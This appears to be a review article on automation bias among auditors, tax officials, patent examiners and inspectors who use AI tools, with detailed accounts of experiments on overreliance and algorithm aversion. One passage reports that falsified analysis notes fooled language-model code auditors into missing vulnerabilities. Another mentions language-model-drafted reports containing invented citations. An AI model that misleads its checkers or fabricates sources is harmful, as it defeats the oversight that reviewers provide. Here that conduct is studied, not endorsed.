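# Automation bias and overreliance among auditors, examiners and inspectors who use AI tools

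## What reviewers' AI tools do and how reliance is measured

Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking, so that the machine's errors become the user's. Much of the early research concerned pilots. The bias matters particularly for reviewers, whose job is to catch other people's mistakes and who now do part of that work with software that also makes mistakes. "Reviewer" here means anyone whose job is to check the work, claims or conduct of others: financial auditors, tax officials, bank supervisors, patent examiners and safety inspectors.

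Researchers disagree about how reviewers respond to AI tools. Some think reviewers defer to them too readily, while others think experienced professionals discount good advice when it comes from a machine. Some argue that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or an opinion they already hold, a pattern called selective adherence. Others focus on institutions, whose targets and procedures may leave officials little room to disagree with a computer. Evidence for one of these views can look like evidence against another unless the reader knows what the tool produced and what the experiment measured.

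### What reviewers check, and with what

Financial auditors check a company's accounts for errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Tax officials check returns, and claims for any benefits the tax office pays, against the facts and the law. Bank supervisors check whether a bank holds enough capital, controls its risks and obeys the rules. The software they use to monitor and examine firms is called supervisory technology. Patent examiners compare a claimed invention with the prior art, the earlier patents and publications that can show it is obvious or not new. Safety inspectors check whether a site, machine or structure is in the condition the rules require.

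Their tools are easiest to sort by output, because the output determines what an undetected error costs.

Some tools produce an estimate. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, mentions software for estimating provisions. A provision is money a company sets aside for a probable future cost, such as losing a lawsuit. If the estimate is 4 million too low and the auditor accepts it, the company's reported profit is 4 million too high, and lenders and investors act on the wrong figure.

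A search tool returns a list of documents, and its user can't tell from the list whether a relevant one is missing. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) that the patent office has expanded its examiners' use of AI search tools while requiring them to review more applications. If the search misses the one publication that describes an invention, the office may grant exclusive rights over something the public already had, and a competitor then has to pay or go to court.

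Tax offices, supervisors and inspectorates often use tools that rank cases or flag those that deserve attention. The software often computes a numerical risk score and flags cases above some threshold. A false flag can lead to an investigation, and perhaps a penalty, for an honest taxpayer or a sound business, while a missing flag leaves a dangerous site or a failing bank unexamined. Lowering the threshold produces fewer missing flags but more false ones. Because a whole agency may work from one ranking, these tools can also easily cause correlated error, where several reviewers make mistakes on the same cases for a shared reason.

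The newest tools draft findings, including a conclusion and the reasons for it. In 2026 the accounting firm KPMG ran more than 100 AI agents (programs that work through many steps towards a goal with little instruction) on the finances of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized firms on the London stock market. The Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which drew on the Financial Times, reported that the agents gathered, analysed and documented data in every phase of the audit and then drafted preliminary conclusions. A conventional human audit ran alongside, and KPMG did not use the experiment to sign off the accounts. Staff still had to set the agents' tasks, supply data from earlier audits and check the work throughout, as Kobie (2026) reported in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. KPMG's UK head of audit,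 Cath Burnet, said that the agents went deeper than the human team and at times asked better questions. She was judging the agents' work, not how many of their mistakes the staff caught.

An error in a drafted finding is harmful because it comes with a supporting argument, ready for someone to sign. The FRC distinguishes five faults in the output of language models: invented information, missing information, distorted meaning, bad reasoning and inconsistency. A single page can contain several of them among correct paragraphs. According to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* (August 2026), an analytical review, which compares figures with expected values, would have exposed a US$200 billion error at EY Canada. A person still signs the finding, and Mark Babington, a director at the FRC, told the Financial Times that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what machines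 produce. Accountability pressure is the expectation of having to justify one's decision or method to someone else.

How often users report finding errors does not measure how well they check for them. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, about 81% of respondents were very or somewhat confident in their AI results. Asked how often they found errors, 28.4% answered "not very often" and 3.4% never, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. These answers could mean that the tools rarely erred or that users rarely checked.

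### Omission, commission and overreliance

A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an auditor might have a language model summarise a year of board minutes, and the summary might leave out a brief discussion of a lawsuit, so the auditor never asks whether the company needs a provision. The FRC uses AI summaries of board minutes as a worked example, in which a hypothetical firm requires auditors to read the minutes themselves. The tool in the example cites a passage for each item in its summary, which helps auditors spot invented items quickly but does not help them find omitted ones.

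Reviewers can miss things even when a tool's output is correct. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may overlook obligations unrelated to leases.

A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an image-recognition tool wrongly marks a weld in a pressure vessel as cracked. The inspector orders the plant to stop and repair the weld, even though the inspector's own ultrasonic reading shows sound metal.

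The plant's owner will probably protest, which may expose the mistake, but nobody protests about a lawsuit missing from a summary. A similar difference appears when the checker is itself a language model, which the FRC mentions as one way to catch faults. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) had language models audit computer code using notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately falsified. False assurances that a safeguard existed cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models responded to an alarm by looking for the safeguard and finding it. These results are about models, not people, but they are a reason not to assume that a second model will catch what the first one left out.

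Overreliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong and the reviewer could have known it. If neither the file nor the reviewer's training could have exposed the error, the fault lies with the tool or with whoever chose it. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is a state of mind, and point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A reviewer who distrusts a tool may therefore still follow it when short of time.

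### Two tests that measure different things

Experiments on reliance mostly use one of two designs. Call them the source test and the wrong-advice test.

The source test gives everyone identical advice and varies only its apparent source. People who give the advice less weight because it comes from a machine show algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the opposite, algorithm appreciation, as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. The same paper uses "aversion" more loosely, for resisting algorithms even when they outperform human judgement. Someone who ignores all advice, from people and machines alike, is averse in this loose sense, but the source test would not detect that aversion.

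In one experiment with auditors, published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), a valuation specialist reached the same conclusion in every condition, and only the extent of the specialist's reliance on AI varied. Such a design can show whether the mention of AI makes auditors discount sound advice, but not whether they would notice unsound advice.

The wrong-advice test presents people with an incorrect output and counts how many follow it, as NASA-funded experiments on simulated flying did in the 1990s. Researchers usually plant a known mistake, called a seeded error, in the material or in the tool's output, because a good tool makes too few errors by itself to give a usable sample. But people rely more on systems they have seen perform accurately, according to experiments cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants who see a wrong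 answer in every third case may therefore become warier than they would be at work, where errors are rare.

A single experiment can test both whether people catch an error and whether its apparent source affects how often they do. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers all saw an unfairly harsh grading error. They were significantly less likely to correct it when they believed an AI system had made it. Because the error stayed the same while its apparent source changed, the difference in corrections measures how the source affects error-catching.

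When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The weight of advice is that movement as a share of the whole distance:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

An auditor first puts a provision at 10 million. The tool's figure is 14 million, and the auditor settles on 12 million. The weight of advice is (12 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the auditor ignored the tool, and 1 means that the auditor adopted its figure. (If the tool's figure equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and has no value.)

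The formula does not include the correct answer, so the weight is 0.5 whether or not the advice was good. If the correct provision is 14 million, this auditor made too little use of good advice. If it is 10 million, the auditor's first estimate was right, and moving toward the tool's figure introduced an error of 2 million.

A reviewer can also discount AI relative to people and still miss its errors. Suppose the correct figure is 10 million and the same auditor would have gone up to 13.2 million had a colleague suggested the 14 million. The weight would be 0.8 for the colleague and 0.5 for the tool, which is algorithm aversion by the source test. Yet the auditor's final figure after using the tool, 12 million, is still 2 million too high because of the tool's mistake.

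For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use cruder measures. The agreement fraction is how often the final decision matches the tool's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it cannot separate reliance from coincidence, since a person may have reached the same decision alone. The switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Like the weight of advice, it requires a first answer, so most researchers have participants decide before the advice appears, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Neither measure can be used when an inspector opens a file with the risk score already on the screen, because there is no first answer to compare.

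### Average accuracy and catching the tool's errors

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives the right answer on 90 of 100 files. A reviewer follows 88 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong answer always leads to a right one.

| | Tool right (90 files) | Tool wrong (10 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows the tool | 88 right decisions | 7 wrong decisions |
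| Reviewer rejects the tool | 2 wrong decisions | 3 right decisions |

With the tool, the reviewer makes 88 + 3 = 91 right decisions, compared with 85 for the reviewer alone and 90 for the tool alone. Average accuracy is therefore highest when the reviewer uses the tool, but the reviewer still misses 7 of the tool's 10 errors, which the review was meant to catch.

Average accuracy hides this because wrong outputs are a small part of the total. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *f* for the share of right outputs that the reviewer follows, and *c* for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. Then

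$$\text{accuracy} = p f + (1 - p)\,c$$

If a tool is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), raising the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*c*) from 0.3 to 1 adds 7 percentage points to accuracy. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.7 of a point. The better the tool, the harder it is to judge from average accuracy how well a reviewer checks it.

Different kinds of reviewer can have the same average. Someone who followed only 81 of the 90 right outputs but rejected all 10 wrong ones would also score 91. That reviewer rejects more correct outputs than the first but lets no tool error through. An organisation that fears one catastrophic miss would want the second reviewer, while an office whose errors are all minor and easy to reverse could be indifferent.

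How many of the seven errors count as overreliance can depend on what the reviewer would have decided alone. Suppose the 85 correct unaided decisions consist of 77 on files where the tool is right and 8 on files where it is wrong, and that the 3 tool errors the reviewer caught are among those 8. Using the tool then turns 11 wrong decisions into right ones and 5 right decisions into wrong ones, which raises the total correct from 85 to 91. The reviewer would have got the other 2 of the 7 wrong anyway. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 7 are overreliance because the reviewer accepted wrong advice. On the "appropriateness" view, only 5 count, because the reviewer started with the right answer and abandoned it only in those cases. In their review, ten studies use each view and two use a third scheme. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance from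 the same behaviour.

Average accuracy still matters, because a reviewer who ignored the tool would avoid all 5 decisions it spoiled but also lose all 11 it rescued. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the expected risk for the whole audit is still lower than with other procedures. To judge that, the firm needs both figures and must know how serious each kind of mistake is. A firm that has measured only average accuracy does not know how much protection its human check provides.

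These measures are all harder to apply when the AI drafts findings. A reviewer may accept a language model's reasoning but reject its conclusion, or keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. The model may also influence the reviewer gradually over a long exchange, with no single moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing drafts with final texts, recording whether users open the sources, and planting errors in controlled studies. Evidence from professionals is even scarcer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and 7 simulated the AI instead of using a real system, so their rates of overreliance are a weak basis for predicting what an experienced auditor will do with an agent's draft.

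## The view that reviewers defer too readily to machines

The case for this view starts with the time that checking takes. An auditor can verify a tool's summary of a contract only by reading the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The summary is usually right, so the auditor usually spends an hour reading and finds no errors. After enough such hours, the auditor reads less and then stops, and the tool's mistakes go into the audit file uncorrected. This can happen even if the auditor is not lazy and does not think highly of computers.

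The temptation grows as tools get better. Suppose that a check takes *k* minutes and always finds an error if there is one, that an undetected error costs *L* minutes to put right later, and that the tool is wrong with probability *q*. Checking then saves time only if

$$qL > k$$

If the tool is wrong once in 10 outputs, a ten-minute check is worthwhile when the loss from an error is equivalent to more than 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the loss has to exceed 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. It can therefore make sense to stop checking a very good tool, provided that the estimated loss includes everyone's losses. Reviewers' own estimates often leave out losses that fall on other people. Investors bear most of the loss from a missing provision, so an auditor who counts only their own time and trouble will stop checking too early.

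Psychologists make a version of the argument that involves less calculation by reviewers, who rely on the tool's signal instead of looking for themselves. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". People also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on AI in medical education.

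### Skitka's flight experiment

In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people watch less closely when a machine is also monitoring. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker continuously on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. These events totaled 100. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the participant did not respond.

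Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions. It was a simple programmed display, not a language model. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and on 6 others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that their other instruments were always accurate. All of them remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate.

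Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid missed, while unaided students missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so ordinary inattention doesn't fully explain the difference in these omission errors. The aided students also made an average of 3.92 of 6 possible commission errors, following the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be right. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

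And yet they did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for the unaided group. Skitka's averages show where the gain and the losses came from:

| Events | Aided students, correct | Unaided students, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figure of about 6 follows from the totals, because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow and so could not make a commission error. Students with the aid gained about 11 events and lost about 6. The first two rows are not quite comparable, because Skitka counted any response to a silent event as a sign that the student had noticed it, but required a correct response on the 88 others. Although the aided students did better on average, they missed 41% of the events that the aid failed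 to announce, compared with 3% for the unaided students. In another experiment in the same report, adding a second crew member did not help.

### Why overtrust is too simple an explanation

Skitka's aided students underestimated how reliable their aid was. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. This is evidence against an obvious explanation for deferring too readily, that people check too little because they believe the machine is more reliable than it is. If that were the cause, telling them the true error rate should fix the problem.

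The students believed, roughly, that the monitor missed nearly one event in five and that the gauges were always right. That gave them a strong reason to watch the gauges, yet they still missed two in five of the unannounced events. Giving them the correct figure for the monitor would, if anything, have made them check less. A general opinion about a machine's reliability doesn't by itself make people look at a gauge at a particular moment, when they are also using a joystick to track a drifting target.

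Individual students' beliefs about the aid still correlated with their errors. Students who thought that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors (correlations of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.59 with commission errors), as did students who said that it let them offload responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions committed fewer (−0.35 and −0.44). Skitka describes this last relationship as positive in the text, but the correlations in the results table are negative. It is also unclear whether the beliefs came before the errors, because the students gave their estimates at the end. A student who kept watching the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes and might have rated it lower for that reason.

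The effort explanation fits all this better than overtrust does, though the experiment doesn't fully support it either. If the aid saved effort, its users should have found the session easier or had more attention left for the joystick. But they reported the same difficulty and effort as the unaided group, and their tracking was not significantly better. The questionnaire may have missed a saving in effort because its questions covered whether students had tried to track better and respond faster, not how often they had looked at the gauges. Skitka's measures also can't distinguish students who saved effort by never looking at a gauge from those who looked and believed the aid anyway.

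### Planted errors and professionals

The experiment on teachers mentioned earlier helps with that last question because checking the advice took almost no effort. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with five answers and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version only one was, so the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI grading system had. No AI had produced it; the researchers had used ChatGPT-4o only to check that such mistakes were realistic.

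The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. With the harsh mark, the teachers' marks averaged 1.39 points from the fair one when they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 when they thought an AI had, a gap about 14% larger. After adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject and county, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the averages were 1.94 for the colleague and 1.82 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The uncertainty around the lenient result is wide enough to include an effect like the harsh one, but a test of the two versions together found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

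So the label made teachers defer more to a machine that was too strict, but not detectably more to one that was too generous. This should perhaps worry people whose job is to look for faults, since a tax official or safety inspector who accepts an AI finding that is too severe makes the same kind of mistake.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under both labels. The proposed mark was 3 points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had set it still finished almost 1.5 points from the fair mark, even with the answer key in front of them. Most of the error therefore came from a general pull towards whatever mark was already on the page, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Effort doesn't easily explain that addition unless the AI label discouraged teachers from counting the correct answers at all, since counting them was equally easy whoever had proposed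 the mark.

Megalokonomou offered another explanation in Monash Business School's account of the work, saying, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the paper's analysis, teachers' perceptions of the grader's ability and responsibility account for over half of the effect. But the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions, though by less in the harsh one, and gave those ratings after marking the exercise. As in Skitka's experiment, a low opinion of the machine did not protect people from its errors.

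Both experiments used a simulated tool. A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 used advice from an actual language model, ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult a version with errors planted in three of the cases.

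Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. On the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Some physicians in the flawed-advice group may therefore have scored well because they never consulted it.

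The trial had no group working without AI, so its 14-point difference may combine the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Only the harm is automation bias. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, did measure clinicians without AI, though it used an AI model for medical images instead of a language model. Unaided clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Their accuracy rose 2.9 points with a standard model and fell 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Most of the difference between good and bad advice was therefore harm, measured against unaided performance. If the physicians in Pakistan behaved similarly, most of their 14 points were also harm, but the two tasks differ enough that this is a guess.

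### What exists for auditors and examiners

Teachers marking work resemble reviewers more closely than physicians making a diagnosis do, because teachers check what somebody else has done. Very few researchers, if any, have planted errors in a language model's output and counted how many auditors or patent examiners catch them.

Some research has examined older tools. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, compared auditors who relied on work by automated tools with auditors who relied on the same work by a member of their team. Those who relied on the tools were less sceptical, meaning less inclined to question evidence and look for more. This effect did not measurably carry over to their next task. The finding directly supports the deference view, but the study measured scepticism, and a less sceptical auditor does not necessarily miss more errors.

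In a 2025 experiment, 173 audit practitioners responded to a scenario in which a data analysis correctly flagged a possible fraud in a company's sales figures. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 54% of those cast as the analysis's developer said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26% of those who had inherited the analysis from somebody else did so, rising to 34% if a memo explained how it had been built. The auditors who let the correct warning pass were not deferring to the machine. But like Skitka's students, the participants did less of their own work on a problem when they had less part in finding it. If that is the underlying trouble, it can lead a reviewer to ignore a good flag as well as to accept a bad all-clear, and counting only the wrong outputs that reviewers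 follow would miss the ignored flags.

Most research on auditors and generative AI has examined questions other than whether auditors defer to it too readily. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. The experiment measures what the tool adds when it works. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose having some auditors do a task on loan losses themselves while others prompt a model to do it, then testing their judgement on a later task. The proposal is undated and has no results, and the model could complete the first task without human help. The study would show whether using AI dulls an auditor's later work, but not whether the auditor notices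 when the AI is wrong.

### Stakes and expertise

Critics can fairly say that much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Skitka's students earned course credit. The Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity, and no pupil received the marks. A professional who knows the subject and has to sign the file might behave quite differently.

Expertise seems to offer little protection against overreliance. The teachers only needed to be able to count to four, and the physicians had medical degrees and training in the weaknesses of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which radiologists with long experience also became less accurate when a simulated AI product misled them. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked on patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment the treatment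 had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice even though they could see that patients had not recovered. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

The evidence on stakes is thinner. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving short puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. One experiment, with 450 participants by PsyPost's count, tested whether financial incentives changed how people used the assistant. Incentives improved overall performance, but faulty AI answers lowered accuracy whether or not they were offered. Small payments for puzzles are a poor substitute for a professional's liability, so this result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

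The only evidence from work with real stakes comes from individual cases. In 2025 the accounting firm Deloitte had to correct an assurance review for the Australian government that cited nonexistent studies and misquoted a judge. An outside expert in welfare law spotted the errors, and Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used a language model in writing the review, as Accounting Today reported. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, mentions several well-known accounting firms whose human reviewers let invented sources through. The reviewers in these cases missed the errors even though professional reputations were at risk. However, the cases can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors, because reports whose reviewers catch an invented source don't make the news.

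Frequent planted errors can make participants wary, so the experiments may understate how much reviewers defer at work. The physicians in the flawed-advice group faced errors in half of their cases, and Skitka warned her participants outright. A reviewer at work, however, can usually make checks that no participant could, such as phoning the client or asking for the original document.

A harder problem for this view is that some professionals undervalue the machine's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. This does not contradict the planted-error results outright, since people can discount a tool and still miss its errors. But it rules out the simplest form of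 the deference view, in which professionals defer to the machine whenever they have one.

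## The view that experienced auditors discount sound AI advice

Auditors can give good advice too little weight, as radiologists did with an AI's predictions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on complex accounting estimates, which are figures in a company's accounts that depend on uncertain values or future events.

One such figure is a bank's allowance for loan losses. Some borrowers will never repay, so a bank reduces its reported profit by the losses it expects. Suppose it has lent 10 million, secured by a building worth 8 million, to a borrower with a 10% chance of defaulting. After a default the bank would sell the building and lose the other 2 million, so its expected loss is 10% of 2 million, or 200,000. If the bank values the building at 9 million instead, the expected loss falls to 100,000. Raising the valuation by an eighth halves the allowance, so managers who want to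 report a higher profit have a reason to choose a high valuation.

Few auditors know enough about property to settle such a question alone, so they call in valuation specialists, who often work for the same audit firm and produce an independent figure. If that figure contradicts management's, the auditor has to decide how large a correction, or adjustment, to propose. Audit firms want AI systems to do some of the specialists' work. In 2016, KPMG was developing one to help evaluate commercial loans.

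### The bank experiment

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate, and varied whether the evidence came from the audit firm's AI system or a human specialist. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 manuscript of the same study, reports the design and the averages. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each led a hypothetical audit of Heartland National Bank. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank's allowance was too small and its earnings were therefore $28 million too high. Some auditors read that the firm's valuation specialists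 had produced this evidence. Others read that it came from an AI system called Amadeus, which existed only as a name and a description. Both groups saw the same evidence and read that their firm considered the source reasonably accurate and had approved it.

The researchers also varied how the bank's managers had updated old property appraisals. In the more structured version, they applied published price indices to every property in the same way. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts relied on their own judgement, using comparable sales, local trends or conversations with brokers. The resulting property values were the same, and in both versions management said that it would prefer no adjustment. The auditors proposed these adjustments on average:

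| Source of the contradicting evidence | Less structured client process | More structured client process |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.13 million | $19.81 million |
| AI system | $19.94 million | $11.20 million |

When the client's process was structured, auditors proposed $8.61 million less if the evidence came from the AI. When the process was unstructured, the difference was $2.19 million, which could be due to chance.

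The auditors had two figures to weigh, so giving less weight to the AI's meant giving more to management's, which they were supposed to be checking. With the structured process, they moved 71% of the way from management's figure to the human specialists' but only 40% of the way to the AI's. (This measure resembles the weight of advice, but it starts from management's figure instead of the auditor's own first estimate.) They would have left an average of $16.80 million of the suspected overstatement in the accounts after hearing from the AI, compared with $8.19 million after hearing from the human specialists.

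The auditors also had reason to suspect management's estimates. Management's structured process used the two most aggressive of the three price indices that the audit firm had examined. A document from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes auditing requirements that prompt auditors to pay more attention to this sort of potential bias in estimates. But a uniform calculation can look objective even when somebody has chosen its inputs to suit themselves, and changing one index would have changed the value of every property. The auditors who discounted the AI most were also favouring the client's mechanical procedure, so their behaviour is hard to describe as a dislike of calculation in general.

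The AI label also did not make management's evidence look better. The auditors rated that evidence more highly when the process was structured, regardless of which source contradicted it. But the higher rating was reliably linked to smaller adjustments only when that source was the AI. The auditors seem to have noticed the same strengths in management's case either way, but given them more weight when the AI disagreed.

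The auditors thought management would be harder to persuade with evidence from the AI, so some may have proposed smaller adjustments because they expected to lose the argument, rather than because they discounted the AI's advice. The result held when the researchers controlled for this belief, although they measured it only after the auditors had made their proposals. Because an adjustment is partly a move in a negotiation, its size is an imperfect measure of what the auditor believes.

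The finding about structure is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had misidentified the specialist or the client's method, and 21 of those were in the AI groups. With all 199 auditors included, the finding that structure widened the gap between the AI and the human specialists was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. The original analysis gave stronger statistical support to the finding that the AI's evidence counted for less overall.

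Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit. Familiarity may since have made auditors more willing to use one, or less willing, because people tend to rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The experiment used a fictional system in the late 2010s, so we can't tell from it which has happened among auditors who now use language models at work.

### Explanations and descriptions

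If auditors discount a system because they can't see how it reached its answer, a fuller explanation should help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this on 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience. The client was a fictional insurer estimating how much it would pay in claims. After the pandemic, its management expected people to travel 16% less than in the past, while the audit firm's specialist expected 10% less. More travel means more car accidents, so the specialist's estimate was higher, at $588 million compared with management's $560 million.

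The gap was again $28 million, and the specialist was again either a group of people or a fictional AI system. Some managers read a brief outline of the specialist's method, and others read the same outline with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

| Source | Brief explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

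With the brief explanation, the managers proposed $6.44 million less when the evidence came from the AI. With the fuller one, the difference disappeared.

The average across the two sources was about $16 million with either explanation, so the extra detail doesn't appear to make auditors rely more on specialists overall. It seems to have raised reliance on the AI and lowered reliance on people by similar amounts. A test of the whole pattern the researchers predicted was significant, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. Nearly a fifth of the managers also misidentified whether people or a system had advised them, which probably made the results less clear.

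In this experiment the added detail always supported the same conclusion. A language model can write a detailed explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so fuller explanations from a firm may make auditors more comfortable without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, changed the description of the algorithm instead. In their 2021 experiment, 100 auditors with an average of seven and a half years' experience reviewed the accounts of an imaginary oil and gas company that had cut the value of a patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's valuation system implied a further cut of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system's algorithms learned and improved over time, while others read that they were fixed. The researchers also varied the forecasts of natural gas prices, on which the patent's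 future revenue depended. Some auditors saw forecasts that broadly agreed and others saw forecasts that diverged widely, but the average was the same in both cases.

When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million with the learning system and $4.97 million with the fixed one. When the forecasts agreed, the figures were $5.74 million and $6.73 million, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the difference when the forecasts diverged was only marginally significant, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction they predicted. But the pattern goes against a common worry in the profession that a system whose workings change will put auditors off because they can't explain it.

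A second experiment measured the weight of advice directly. The 145 participants, recruited online, had business degrees but were not auditors. Each estimated the patent's value, saw the system's estimate and then gave a final figure. Under high uncertainty, the average weight was 0.75 for the learning system and 0.63 for the fixed one. Under low uncertainty, the averages were 0.62 and 0.64, respectively.

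These weights are substantial, especially because the advice carried no independent information about the patent's value. To keep the distance constant, the researchers always set the system's estimate 20% below the participant's first entry. Someone who began at 50 million saw 40 million, and someone who began at 100 million saw 80 million for the same patent. Participants couldn't have known this, so moving most of the way towards the system's estimate doesn't count as overreliance. But it suggests that discounting may be weaker when no human expert or client offers a rival figure.

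Neither experiment included a human specialist, so they can't show whether auditors would have given the same advice more weight from a person. They do show that the wording of a system's description changed how much auditors relied on it. Ulla likewise concluded in Gies Business' *Study* (2025), which also reports the paper's publication in *The Accounting Review*, that how a firm describes a system's capabilities can significantly influence how much its staff rely on it. That should perhaps make firms uneasy, since the auditors saw no evidence of how well either system performed.

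Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a record of high but imperfect accuracy increased people's reliance on human advisers more than on algorithmic ones. This difference was larger for decisions about what to report in the accounts than for decisions about running the business. They attribute the difference to people penalizing algorithms more severely than human advisers for mistakes.

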